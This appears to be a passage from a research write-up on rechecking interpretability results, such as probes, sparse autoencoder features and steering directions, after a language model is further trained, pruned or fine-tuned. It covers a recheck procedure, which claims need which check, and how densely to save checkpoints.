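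In their case study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B, the base and chat models shared only 5 of the 64 features that responded most selectively to harmful requests. Removing a direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%. Someone who relied on the base model's feature labels would have intervened on mostly the wrong features.

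Training the autoencoder further on the new model may not restore individual features. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M repeatedly on its own text and compared it with a control trained on real text. With each of five generations, frozen autoencoders fell further behind their performance on the control. Training them further closed most of the gap in reconstruction, but classifiers that used only a few features still did worse than on the control, though those that used all features did not.

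A rotation can weaken individual features without worsening reconstruction. Suppose one feature has a strength of 1 whenever a property is present. If the adapted autoencoder splits it between two features at 45 degrees, each has a strength of 0.71. Together they reconstruct the activation equally well, but either one alone is a weaker signal. Gupte and colleagues found no consistent weakening of individual features in Gemma-2-2B. Its reconstruction worsened most in a late layer and hardly at all in an early one. Each training run used a single seed, so the difference between the two models could partly be chance.

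They also give a formula for the cost of a stale dictionary. For a linear autoencoder that keeps a fixed number of directions, it is

$$S_t=\mathrm{tr}\big[(P_t-P_0)\,\Sigma_t\big],$$

where $\Sigma_t$ is the covariance of the current activations, and $P_0$ and $P_t$ project onto the old and the best current directions. If the best directions capture 90% of the variance and the old ones 70%, staleness costs 20% and adapting the autoencoder can't recover the other 10%.

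An autoencoder trained before pruning can still work well afterward if the pruning method is good. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested an existing autoencoder on Gemma 3 1B after pruning half the model's weights. The variance the autoencoder left unexplained rose from 1.1% to 2.4% with a pruning method that considers how strongly each weight's input is active, and to 7.7% with one that removes the smallest weights. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025) used the first method on GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B. The original autoencoders performed about as well on the pruned models as newly trained ones.

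Reinforcement learning can also leave a dictionary mostly usable. *SAEPO* (2026) reports that 94.3% to 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active features in Qwen3-1.7B were still in the top 1,000 after training. But a feature can start to activate in different contexts while remaining active just as often, so this result doesn't show that the labels still apply.

### Rerun, refit, compare, intervene

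A recheck can start with one instrument and one intervention:

1. Run the frozen instrument on the reference inputs at the new checkpoint, with its original preprocessing and threshold.
2. Refit it there with the same training inputs, labels, layer and settings.
3. Compare both scores with the original one. Refitting the original probe on several subsets of its training data gives a noise floor.
4. Repeat one causal intervention from the original study, along with an equally large change in a random direction.

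| Frozen probe | Refitted probe | Intervention | Likely meaning | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Same effect | The result still holds for these inputs | Nothing |
| Worse | Unchanged | Works with the refitted direction | The direction has moved | The instrument |
| Worse | Worse | Weaker with either direction | The information is lost, or a linear probe can't read it | Probes at other layers, then the whole analysis |
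| Unchanged | Unchanged | Much weaker | The model relies less on this information | The circuit |

When the direction has moved, a map between the old and new activations may be enough to repair a probe without new labels. This repaired all 111 stale probes in Duan's test, though a probe counted as repaired if it recovered only half of its lost AUROC or if its AUROC rose above 0.70.

The intervention needs repeating because its effect can change as much as a probe's score. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia-1.4B's activations toward the answer that a probe had read from them. This lowered the model's accuracy from 25.5% to 23.8% at step 8,000 but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at step 143,000. The effect may have changed partly because the probe had improved. At step 8,000, pushing toward the probe's answer corrected 56 of 298 errors, while pushing toward the known correct answer corrected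 239. Using the known answer helps distinguish changes in the model from changes in the probe.

Such steering shows that the model responds to a direction, but not that it normally uses it. Removing the direction is a better test of use, although later layers may partly compensate. Copying activations between checkpoints can also show where the change is. Laubrock had a checkpoint from every post-training stage for two models. In both, copying activations from the middle layers onward transferred the change in authorship judgments only if the activations came from positions after the text. A recheck that covered only positions within the text would have missed this.

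### Which claims need which check

Researchers should use the frozen probe to recheck claims about a direction, such as "this direction signals a harmful request". If a monitor relies on the direction, the check should use the monitor's threshold. A refitted probe is enough to check the weaker claim that a layer contains the information. For a sparse autoencoder feature, researchers should look again at the inputs that activate it most, since good reconstruction doesn't show that its label is still correct.

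Rechecking a claim about a component, such as "this head copies the name", requires disabling or patching that component again. A probe can't replace this test, because it shows what a layer contains but not which component put it there. Rechecking a claim about an algorithm requires testing each step. A claim about an algorithm can remain true when a claim about a component fails, as in the Pythia models where heads switched roles but the algorithm stayed the same.

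A claim that training has removed an ability needs a refitted probe as well as a behavioural test. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the fast suppression of behaviour from a slower drift in representations. One of its tests fits a probe only on rules that fine-tuning keeps and applies it to rules that fine-tuning deletes. A high score means that the deleted rules' representations are intact and match those of the kept rules. A low score could mean that the representations are lost or that they have moved, and distinguishing the two would require a probe trained on the deleted rules.

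### How densely to save checkpoints

Guaranteeing $k$ checkpoints inside a transition of $L$ steps requires saving one at least every $L/k$ steps. For example, if a probe can go from working to failing within 1,500 steps, capturing three checkpoints in that period requires saving one every 500 steps. Checkpoints 10,000 steps apart would usually show only that the probe worked before the transition and failed after it.

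The first checkpoint also has to come before the change being studied. Ravulapalli and Chadha wanted to know whether information became readable before the model began to use it, but their probe was already above its baseline at the first checkpoint, so they couldn't tell when the information first became readable. Checkpoint spacing that grows with the step number suits early training, but a run also needs dense checkpoints around any planned change of data, objective or learning rate.

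Saving activations takes much less storage than saving weights. A 7-billion-weight model takes 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so saving it every 500 steps for 100,000 steps takes 2.8 TB. Activations for 1,000 reference inputs, at one token per input and 32 layers with 4,096 channels each, take 0.26 GB per checkpoint, or about 52 GB in total. Saved activations are enough for frozen probes, refitted probes and maps between checkpoints, but interventions need the weights. A developer can keep the weights from the last few thousand steps and delete most of them later unless the activations change suddenly. If the deleted weights are needed after all, retraining from the last checkpoint kept before them, with the same optimizer state and data order, should roughly reproduce them.

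How often to recheck a result depends on the interpretability tool that produced it. Running the tool on checkpoints 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 steps after the one it was built on shows when its score first falls outside the tolerance. Rechecking at half that number of steps leaves some room for error, as long as the training conditions stay the same. After a change of data, objective or learning rate, the old estimate no longer applies, and the first recheck should come within a few hundred steps.
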